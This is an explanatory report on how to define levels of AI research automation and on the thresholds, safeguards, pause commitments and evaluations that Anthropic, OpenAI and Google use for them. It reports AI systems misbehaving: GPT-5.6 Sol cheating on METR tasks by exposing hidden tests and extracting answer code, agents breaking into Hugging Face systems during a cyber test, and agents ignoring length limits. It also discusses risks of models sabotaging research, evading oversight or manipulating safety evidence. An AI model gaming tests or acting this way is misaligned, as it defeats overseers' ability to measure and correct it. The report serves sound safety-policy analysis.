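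A sector reaches adequacy when AI systems can first produce some output without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner can do no better than defer to the computer on every move.

People and machines depend on each other, so the loss from removing people and the loss from removing machines need not add up to 100 per cent. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent without modern machinery, but farming has not reached adequacy because yields would fall to nothing without people. People may still matter a great deal at parity. For example, a company would have reached parity if its research slowed by 70 per cent without its people and by 80 per cent without its AI.

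The blogger had earlier used a stricter milestone for the full automation of AI research, under which the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25 per cent, a threshold the blogger calls arbitrary. The three milestones also apply separately to AI production, which includes chip factories and power stations, so a company could reach supremacy in research and still need people to build its data centres.

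### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI names its milestones after jobs. The "automated research intern" does well-defined tasks under human direction. The next milestone, the "automated AI researcher", can "work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment" and so enable iterative improvements. Both definitions mention the human role, and the intern's includes a task length, but neither specifies a success rate, a cost or the share of research that the system has to do.

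A title such as "intern" can also suggest more than its definition requires. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the intern as several agents that carry out parts of the work human researchers decide needs doing. In March, Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, called the goal an "autonomous" intern, whereas OpenAI's September announcement said "automated" and presented that as the original goal. The difference may come only from the reporting, but it matters for judging the claim. After the announcement, the forecasting service FutureSearch gave a 43 per cent chance to a version of the milestone that requires autonomy.

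### One system on every scale

A hypothetical system writes nearly all of a company's code and completes most experiments from a short brief, but it cannot choose research directions. It costs several hundred dollars a day for each researcher who uses it. The researcher working on sparse attention could give it her plan and get back working code, finished runs and a first set of results. She would still have to decide whether long texts were worth a month of work.

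| Scale | Where the system stands | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AL4 for coding and most experiments, AL0 or AL1 for choosing directions | People supervise the first two and do the third themselves |
| *ZGCM-1* | L4 at most | People set the objectives |
| Levels of AGI | Consultant for autonomy, unknown for performance | It works when asked, and nobody has compared it with skilled people |
| Greenblatt | Somewhere between 1x and 3x, perhaps higher | It depends on how much of people's useful time the system frees |
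| AI Futures Project | At or just below automated coder | "Nearly all" of the code may not be enough to replace the coders |
| Planned Obsolescence | Probably below adequacy | Research stops when the existing plans run out |
| OpenAI | Research intern | It does defined tasks under direction |

Greenblatt's scale leaves the widest range. Owen's interviewees disagreed about how much time such a system would save. A researcher would be 2.5 times as fast if it automated 60 per cent of her work, but only about 1.05 times as fast if it saved three days in a sixty-day project. Measured in time alone, a 3x AI has to save people two-thirds of their working hours, and a 10x AI has to save them nine-tenths.

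Epoch AI's scale and the adequacy test also differ because the system does most of the hours of work but cannot do one task that all the rest depends on. Epoch AI's ratings for coding and experiments reflect the hours of work it does, but the missing task puts it below adequacy. That placement is uncertain, since thousands of agents trying directions at random might eventually improve something, which is all adequacy requires.

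The system's cost affects only some of its placements. At $600 a day, about what the median user in OpenAI's research organisation consumes at customer prices, it would cost $150,000 over 250 working days. That is probably less than a leading AI company pays a researcher, so the system would fit Greenblatt's budget. At $7,000 a day, which OpenAI's heaviest users exceed, it would cost $1.75 million and probably would not fit. Its place on Epoch AI's scale would be the same at either price.

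The system may meet OpenAI's definition of an automated AI researcher, since it works under supervision and furthers progress. OpenAI does not claim to have reached that milestone, so it presumably means more by the term than its definition requires.

### What makes a level usable

A company could choose any of these levels for its rules, but outsiders need a way to check whether a system has reached it. They cannot see how productive a company's staff would be without AI. Greenblatt thinks uplift trials, in which people work with and without AI, could in principle measure the acceleration of engineering work. Testing parity directly would mean stopping the people or the AI systems. A system could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it. OpenAI's intern is easier to test, but Gear Live objects in *OpenAI Says It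 Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Authorisation is probably the easiest to check, because an auditor could ask who approved a training run.

The levels also need to come in a fixed order. Adequacy, parity and supremacy do so by definition. At parity, the loss from removing the AI is greater than the loss from removing the people. No loss can exceed 100 per cent, so the loss from removing the people must be less than 100 per cent, which meets the definition of adequacy. The AI Futures Project's order is closer to a forecast, since a system could learn to choose good research directions before it could handle the last difficult parts of coding. The level that a test corresponds to can also shift. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, notes in its scale for AI's language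 ability that this may happen when a test's organisers make it harder.

A company might also reach a level just by relabelling its tasks. Suppose AI leads four of the ten tasks on a list, and all four are coding tasks. If the company splits each of these four into three, AI leads 12 of 18 tasks, and its share rises from 40 to 67 per cent although nobody is working differently. Epoch AI splits a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This rule limits the problem if whoever applies it is impartial. Tasks can also disappear for good reasons. For example, AI systems may not need memos summarising their findings if they can share results in other ways.

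Finally, a level used in a safety rule should correspond to a change in risk. Pistillo and colleagues think risk changes most when AI systems take over decisions. An agent that sets directions could steer research towards designs that people find harder to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. An agent that can authorise deployment could release other agents with inadequate safeguards. Reviewers may also find bad intentions harder to spot in a research agenda than in a narrow task. By this standard, the example system has not reached the most dangerous stage, though Pistillo and colleagues think agents could already use their part in research to interfere with training or evaluations.

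AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it, which is a reason to set an earlier level. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, objected that the report's argument missed this possibility. A rule triggered only by a superhuman AI researcher would not apply if people still chose every research direction but new models arrived three times as fast. This makes it hard to meet all the requirements with one level. Labour acceleration is more closely related to speed than who authorises a decision, but it is much harder to observe.

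### Uneven abilities

AI systems do not improve at every part of research together, which makes a single level less useful. *ZGCM-1* rates the autonomy that AI could have at different stages of development from L2 to L4, with considerably more scope for autonomy in operational tasks than in design.

An average hides these differences, including the example system's inability to choose research directions. Suppose that building and running experiments together take 70 per cent of a researcher's hours, and that the system is at AL4 for both and at AL1 for Epoch AI's other four categories. Its average is 3.1 if the categories are weighted by hours, but 2 if all six count equally.

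The highest levels have the opposite problem. A system does not count as TEDAI until it beats experts at virtually everything, so a few persistent weaknesses could delay the label until long after the system was far better than people at most research. Greenblatt has since narrowed the definition by excluding very job-specific experience, such as an engineer's detailed knowledge of a particular operation in the chip supply chain.

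One reply to this objection is to replace the single level with a profile of scores. *ZGCM-1* recommends describing autonomy for each task, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* also proposes reporting capability, reliability, risk and other properties separately from autonomy. The shadow evaluations show why reliability needs its own score, since the agents needed almost no help but their papers failed as research.

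A profile describes a system better, but a safety rule still has to specify which scores require action. Epoch AI's researchers admit that setting those thresholds would require knowing which tasks AI has to automate to set off an intelligence explosion. They also warn that future AI systems might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, which a list based on human work would not cover. A company could require safeguards when either direction-setting or authorisation reached AL4, whatever the other scores were. It would still need a separate measure of pace, because the example system might double the speed of researchers' work while both scores stayed at AL1.

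## Which thresholds have AI companies adopted, and what do they require?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published thresholds for research automation that would oblige them to act. All three consider whether AI could replace their researchers and whether it has sped up progress. They disagree about how large a speedup is dangerous, and they have promised different responses to it.

### Anthropic's entry-level researcher

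Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no threshold for AI research when it appeared in 2023. Anthropic added one in October 2024 for systems that could significantly advance AI development. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two reasons: such systems could make AI advance faster than the company could assess the risks, and they might be an early sign that AI could soon automate research in other fields.

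In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold in two. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, so the comparison covers only work done at a computer. It would cross the higher one by causing "dramatic acceleration" in effective scaling, the growth of effective compute. Once a model crossed the lower threshold, Anthropic had to write an affirmative case explaining how the model might do harm by pursuing its own goals and how the company had reduced that risk.

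The lower threshold proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to be confident and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5, and so did much of what the threshold would have required.

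Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The July 2026 version has no threshold at the level of a junior researcher. It has a separate threshold for sabotage, which applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and are capable of some independent and covert action. Because this threshold depends partly on how a company uses its models, Anthropic no longer has to decide which jobs a model could do before it considers sabotage.

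### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic kept the acceleration threshold in the rewrite. In February, it described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either twice as much progress or twice as much output from each researcher. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant twice as much progress, and revised the definition again in July.

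Under the July edition, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is for its models to become able to "fully substitute" for all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic could meet this condition without dismissing anyone, because the models only need to be able to do the work. But they must be able to do all of it, so a system that could run every experiment but could not choose research directions would fall short.

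The other way is dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defines as twice the baseline rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. Its example is a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement. Researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive to achieve this. By Greenblatt's formula, they would have to work about 4.3 times as fast if they lose a quarter of their extra speed for lack of computing power.

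The pace must be double each of two baselines. One is the fastest progress Anthropic has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. The other is the pace it would expect today without that help. Suppose capabilities once rose by 10 points a year on some index, and without AI would now rise by only 6 because good ideas have become harder to find. If they actually rise by 13, AI has more than doubled the pace, but Anthropic has not met its threshold, which would require 20.

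Anthropic intended this result. It does not want to count the threshold as crossed while overall progress is steady or slowing, however much AI contributes, because whatever is slowing progress might continue to offset AI's contribution. The threshold is supposed to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic concedes "has proven difficult to operationalize". This reasoning works if the only danger is runaway progress. But in the example, AI accounts for more than half of the company's progress, and people may already have lost much of their understanding of the work even though the company is still far from the acceleration threshold.

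Anthropic doesn't specify which years the baseline covers, so someone has to decide when AI's help became significant. Choosing a late date would include some AI-assisted years in the baseline and make the threshold harder to reach.

A doubling of pace counts only if automated research or engineering is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity. Anthropic does not need to prove that AI was a cause. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

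Anthropic has no separate early-warning threshold below this line, and says only that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter duties, may be sensible. Its original policy included a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. The remaining margin is that Anthropic can meet the threshold when it expects a doubling, before it has observed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company declared on this basis that it had met the threshold, though it did not think its newest released model had done so.

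### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", and a Critical one could introduce "unprecedented new pathways", as quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*.

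OpenAI rates a model High for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. OpenAI does not quantify this help. Such an assistant would free a lot of time for a researcher who spends the day debugging, but much less for one who spends it waiting for processors. The fixed 2024 baseline is useful because people get used to their tools. A researcher who compared each new model only with the last one might never notice a large change, even if the total change since 2024 was enormous.

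Critical means that a model can improve itself recursively, with AI research fully automated. OpenAI accepts either of two indicators of this. The leading indicator is an agent that works as a superhuman research scientist, which could exist before anyone saw its effect on progress. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with the faster pace lasting for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

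At double the pace, those 20 weeks would become ten. A company progressing three or four times as fast as in 2024 could therefore far exceed Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's lagging indicator. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counts model generations and Anthropic considers capabilities overall. OpenAI's indicator is also designed to be met only after the pace has held for several months. If a generation takes four weeks and "several months" means three, the company will have built about three new generations before it can confirm this.

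Any warning therefore has to come from the leading indicator, which is vague. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI does not explain how a superhuman research scientist differs from today's models, which already outdo people at some narrow tasks. It also reports that outside organisations had evaluated GPT-5.5's biological and cyber capabilities, but nobody outside OpenAI had evaluated self-improvement. It argues that independent bodies should decide when a model has crossed the threshold, because OpenAI has a commercial interest in continuing.

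OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company declared a model Critical for the first time in September 2026, but for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes an OpenAI post from the same month: "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today." In effect, this means that no model has reached Critical for self-improvement, but it leaves open whether one has reached High. OpenAI's research intern is at least close to an engineering assistant, but to reach High it would have to help every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would, and that is for OpenAI to judge.

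These definitions may change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed thresholds first outlined there. In July, OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their cyber skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that rapid progress in the company's own research had made stronger monitoring and containment more urgent. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It did this mainly because of cyber risk, so these pauses do not show how it would respond to a self-improvement threshold.

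### Google's acceleration and automation levels

Google sets one level for faster progress and another for replacing researchers. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), a model reaches the acceleration level when people have used it to speed up AI development, "resulting in AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". The model must already have caused the acceleration, whereas Anthropic can act on what it expects. Google does not say how much acceleration is substantial or which years count as historical, so two people could agree on the pace of progress and still disagree about whether a model had reached the level.

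A model reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to make AI more capable, at about the same total cost. Google probably means every such team, since otherwise a system that could replace only a small group with a narrow job would qualify. The cost condition is stricter than Anthropic's, under which a system could cost up to five times as much as the people it replaced.

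Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below these levels to catch models that might reach the full level before their next assessment. The framework gives no values for these thresholds. When a model reaches one, Google works out how close it is to the full level and prepares a response plan. Most plans will involve stronger safeguards, but if Google decides that the model is still far from the full level and the risk remains acceptable, the plan may be to change the alert threshold. That makes sense if the threshold was too low, but it also allows Google to respond to a warning by raising the threshold that triggered it.

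In April 2026 Google added a lower level for models that understand their own situation and can get around basic oversight. Once Google can no longer rule out that such a model would significantly undermine human control, it has to assess the risk periodically, including from its own staff's use of the model. This level does not measure research ability, but a model that helps with research could reach it long before the model speeds up progress.

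Google is willing to use its own research progress as evidence of whether a model can speed up AI research. It does not expect anyone outside the company to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so its own staff should be among the first to see a speedup. With weapons, by contrast, outsiders may try harder than Google's testers to get dangerous help from a model, so the company has to be cautious about what its tests miss.

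The public may not find out as quickly, because the framework does not require Google to announce that a model has reached either level. Google aims to inform the authorities if a model that has reached a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", and may inform other organisations. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new lower levels but finds the governance section thin because it leaves Google relying on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

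The three sets of rules compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must AI replace? | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Not stated as a staff group; Critical includes a superhuman research scientist | Any team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| What must speed up? | Progress in overall capabilities | Progress between model generations (Critical); High measures help to researchers | AI progress |
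| Baseline | Fastest extended progress without significant AI help, and the pace expected without it | 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| Number | 2 times | 5 times for Critical, none for High | None |
| Evidence accepted | Observed or expected pace, with AI a plausible cause | A superhuman agent, or a faster pace for several months | Tests, expert judgement and Google's own research progress |
| Main duty | Risk reports, sometimes with outside review; delay only in certain competitive situations | Security at High, a halt at Critical until safeguards exist | Stronger security and an internal safety case |
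| Latest declared status | Met in November 2026, based on expected progress | Full autonomy "not happening", September 2026 | No duty to announce it |

### What the safeguards do

The most common requirement is security to keep thieves from copying a model's weights and using the model to speed up their own AI research. Google recommends Security Level 3 for its acceleration level and Level 4 for automation, on a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3 may include measures that prevent anyone from accessing the weights alone, and Level 4 may include isolating the weights and strengthening data centres. Google accepts the lower level for acceleration because it expects the speed-up to come from several models built into a company's working methods, so someone who stole only the weights would benefit less.

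OpenAI requires its High standard of security when a model reaches High in self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that High capabilities in biology trigger safeguards against misuse as well. Anthropic thinks the whole industry should have security at about RAND's Level 4 once AI can automate research, but its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research projects, which it had launched by April 2026. None of these measures limits what a company does with its own model, so even a perfectly secure company could develop AI too fast for its safety staff to keep up.

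Monitoring addresses that problem more directly. Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development work. It would use AI to search the logs for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with the document describing how Claude should behave. This would help people follow work they no longer do themselves, but they would depend on one AI system to report problems with another. Google's list of possible safeguards includes limiting what a model can do, auditing it, and reading the reasoning it writes before it acts.

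A third duty is to argue that the risk is acceptable. Google requires a safety case for a model that has reached a research level before customers can use it, and before staff can use it for risky purposes such as automating AI research. An internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can train the model further without a safety case, but it must meet the security requirement. Google schedules its full capability assessment before a model's first external release, but staff may already be using the model for research by then. Google also checks models during development, but leaves the timing of many of those checks to its own discretion.

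Anthropic publishes its reasoning in risk reports every three to six months. These must cover any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Once the automated research threshold is crossed, outside review is also compulsory, but only if the company has removed so much from the public report that readers could not properly judge it. The reviewers get a nearly complete version and can publish their disagreements. They cannot block anything, and they receive the report after the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy have approved it.

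Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A company that crosses the threshold should be able to argue that its models will not make any user, even one backed by a powerful state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Since AI systems may have done much of the research behind the argument, the company should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. Anthropic hopes to follow these recommendations but does not promise to do so alone.

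Some of Anthropic's plans do not depend on the threshold. One goal was to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, with an automated system tested on its biological weapons safeguards. Five weeks later, Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold. The goal had therefore served as a deadline for preparing, which may be more useful than a duty that begins only once the danger exists.

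The strongest requirement is to halt further development, which OpenAI promises to do at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It has not said what those safeguards would be for self-improvement, so outsiders cannot tell how long a halt would last. A Critical label also does not necessarily keep a model from customers. In the Astra case, OpenAI released a restricted version within days of designating the model Critical. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI might adjust its requirements for a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

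### How Anthropic changed its pledge to pause

Anthropic previously had a simpler rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The commitment did not depend on what other companies did, so Anthropic would have to stop if it could not make a model safe enough, even if that meant falling behind.

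The February 2026 rewrite removed this unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, citing a collective action problem. If a careful company pauses while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The risk could then be higher than if nobody had paused. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

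Anthropic now commits to a delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its automated research threshold. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic must match their safety or delay until it does. If a competitor merely adopts one better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it but not necessarily a delay.

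This leaves out the case in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, where the pressure to hurry and the argument against pausing alone are both strongest. Anthropic may also be unable to tell which situation it is in, since it would need to know what its rivals have built and how safe those systems are. It acknowledges this and says it would use its best judgement. It also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases, and in April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

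If a major part of Anthropic's case for going ahead is that other companies' systems pose similar risks, the chief executive needs the explicit agreement of the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, to approve the report. In that case, Anthropic must also describe what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, included the change in a list of grievances in October 2026, describing the new policy as abandoning "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, responded to the list by citing sacrifices the company had made, including delaying Mythos and supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law. Those steps are evidence that Anthropic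 will sometimes make sacrifices for safety, but they do not replace the old promise, which was meant to bind the company even when it would rather not make them.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, is more sympathetic. It concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company would not keep. It also welcomes the new risk reports, though they still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. Its main concern is that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI already had its exception for rivals' models by then. Google has a similar exception for security, which lets it accept less than its recommended level if its protection matches what others give comparable models. Each company's safeguards can therefore depend partly on what the others do, and none of the three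 frameworks gives an outside body the power to decide whether a rival's conduct justifies an exception.

Anthropic has since taken some steps to slow down that go beyond a fixed rule, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as voluntary. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if its progress on safety was not good enough by January.

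He recommended a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days between finishing a model and using it to build others. If new models came every two months and each depended on the last one's help, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter, while a 60-day wait would double it. Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time, but it could also shorten it because the wait is voluntary.

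## Can tests on research tasks show which level a system has reached?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have a threshold that a model can cross by becoming able to do researchers' work. The most direct way to check for that ability is to give the model research tasks. Such tests can sometimes rule a level out, but they are much worse at showing that a system has reached one. Some of the most useful tests also no longer distinguish between new models.

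### Turning tasks into a level

A tester starts with a task that has a definite goal, such as making a program run faster without changing its output. She sets up a closed computing environment with the code and data the task needs, and writes a scorer, a program that checks the result. The model usually works through a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. A poor scaffold or a small budget can make a capable model fail, so she has to work hard to help it succeed. She also needs skilled people to try the same tasks, because a score of 60 per cent means little unless she knows how well people do.

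To turn a test score into a capability level, an evaluator has to choose a threshold and argue that any system scoring above it has reached the level. METR's template for developers behind the frontier uses 45 per cent on a coding benchmark, but only to decide when closer checks begin, so a badly chosen threshold does limited damage. A threshold for "could replace the research staff" needs much stronger support, and nobody knows what a system at that level would score because nobody has seen one yet.

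### METR's time horizon

METR expresses its results in human working time, which is easier to interpret than a percentage. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes the method, which began with 170 tasks from three collections of software and research problems. The tasks take humans between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

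Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR records how often they succeed. An agent may finish in minutes what takes a person hours, but its own speed does not enter the calculation. METR then fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. It can be written as:

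chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time (its 50 per cent time horizon), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β).

A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours and a β of 1 would complete 92 per cent of one-hour tasks, 80 per cent of three-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 48-hour tasks. A second model with the same 50 per cent horizon but a β of 0.5 would have an 80 per cent horizon of only 45 minutes, a quarter of the first model's three hours. A safety rule that uses time horizons therefore has to specify the success rate.

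The human times are also biased because they exclude people who give up or fail, so the recorded length of a hard task may be shorter than the time a typical professional would need.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR estimated a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. In 2025 METR thought horizons might be doubling every four months, and at that rate the range covers about nine months of progress. A company with a threshold at four hours could not have told whether this model had crossed it. The estimate was still useful, because METR only needed to know that the model was a modest step beyond GPT-5, a model it had already judged unlikely to lead to dangerous research automation.

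### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026 METR also had to deal with cheating, which was a harder problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or does something the task forbids. In one case, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

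The time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. Suppose a company had promised stronger security for any model with a horizon of at least 40 hours, or one working week. Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's usual method and well above it under either of the other two methods, although the model and its answers are the same in all three.

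METR normally counts cheating as failure because a model that steals the answer has not done the work. But Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, so this method can underestimate it. Discarding the attempts avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. Counting them as successes credits the model with engineering it never did, though finding a hidden test suite also takes some skill. If the purpose is to rule out a dangerous level, underestimating the model is worse than overestimating it, so counting cheating as failure is not the cautious choice.

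METR considers none of the three values robust, but it still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the model's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. The inference is reasonable, but it relies on the trend, which is least reliable when progress suddenly speeds up. The other scores came from OpenAI, which also had the legal right to block any of METR's conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions because of OpenAI's review.

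### Tests closer to a company's own research

Most of METR's tasks are ordinary software work. RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems that is now part of METR's suite, was an early attempt to test work closer to AI research. Models outperformed experts at two hours, but experts did better over longer periods. This suggested that the agents of the time found easy improvements quickly but made poor use of extra time.

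Anthropic's training-code task leaves more room for a model to improve because a program can always run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach 4 times, but the human comparison is secure only near that level, which the models have long since passed. Programmers usually find the easy gains first, and later ones might take weeks or be beyond most people. Treating a 52-fold speed-up as a little under three successive fourfold ones, each taking a person a working day, gives about three days' work, which could therefore be much too low.

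In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic introduced an internal test called CoBench, built from problems that arose at the company and that its staff later solved. TheZvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a blogger's review, explains that a model has to find the root cause of each problem, and that Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3. A more capable model known only as Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use, scored 62.8. Anthropic treats a score of 85 per cent as the sign that a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

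TheZvi's review does not explain how the 85 per cent mark was derived, and the test's design does not suggest an obvious answer. Anthropic's staff solved every problem on the test, so as a group they would score 100 per cent, but that does not show how well one researcher would do on colleagues' problems. If a typical researcher could diagnose half of them, Model 2 would already be better at this than the people it might replace, but if the typical figure were 95 per cent, a model at 85 would still be worse. A mark somewhat below 100 makes sense because the records of some old problems are probably incomplete, but that does not explain why it should be 85 rather than 75 or 95.

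The meaning of the 85 per cent mark also depends on which problems Anthropic left out. Suppose it removed half of the original set, and Model 2 can solve all the removed problems. Model 2 would then score about 81 per cent on the full set, compared with 62.8 per cent on the harder half. If Anthropic later removed the problems Model 2 solves reliably, the test would be harder, and the next model would need to be considerably better to reach the same 85 per cent.

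The scores may also be fairly noisy. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic chose the problems partly because they were hard for Mythos Preview. With 100 problems, a score near 60 per cent would have a standard error of about five points, so the 4.5-point gap between these two models could easily be chance, and even Model 2's eight-point lead over Mythos Preview would be uncertain.

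Most importantly, CoBench covers only part of the job, whereas Anthropic's threshold covers all of it, including deciding what to study. Someone had already noticed each problem in CoBench and thought it worth solving, and the system only has to find the cause. A score of 85 per cent would be a good reason to investigate much more closely, but it would not establish that the system could fully substitute for Anthropic's staff. A lower score would not prove that models are safely below the threshold either, unless Anthropic could show that any system able to replace its staff would reach 85 per cent.

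### Research without a scorer

Automatically scored tests leave out much of what makes research difficult, such as deciding what evidence would answer a question or when to abandon an idea. One alternative is to have an AI system write papers and submit them to a conference. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 submitted three manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a major AI conference, and one scored high enough to be accepted.

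Kirgis and colleagues argue that a paper's acceptance is weak evidence because peer review is inconsistent. NeurIPS has twice had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the successes. If each weak paper has a one-in-ten chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has about a 65 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted.

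The shadow evaluations avoid both problems, because the reviewers had spent months on the same question and the team reported every run. They also give more detail than the overall rejections. One paper got 3 out of 4 for originality but 1 for clarity, so the agents' ideas were not its main weakness. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first 10 of their 144 hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach after that. The agents' automated reviews had found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents also ignored explicit length limits, which would have made both papers ineligible at the conferences they were written for.

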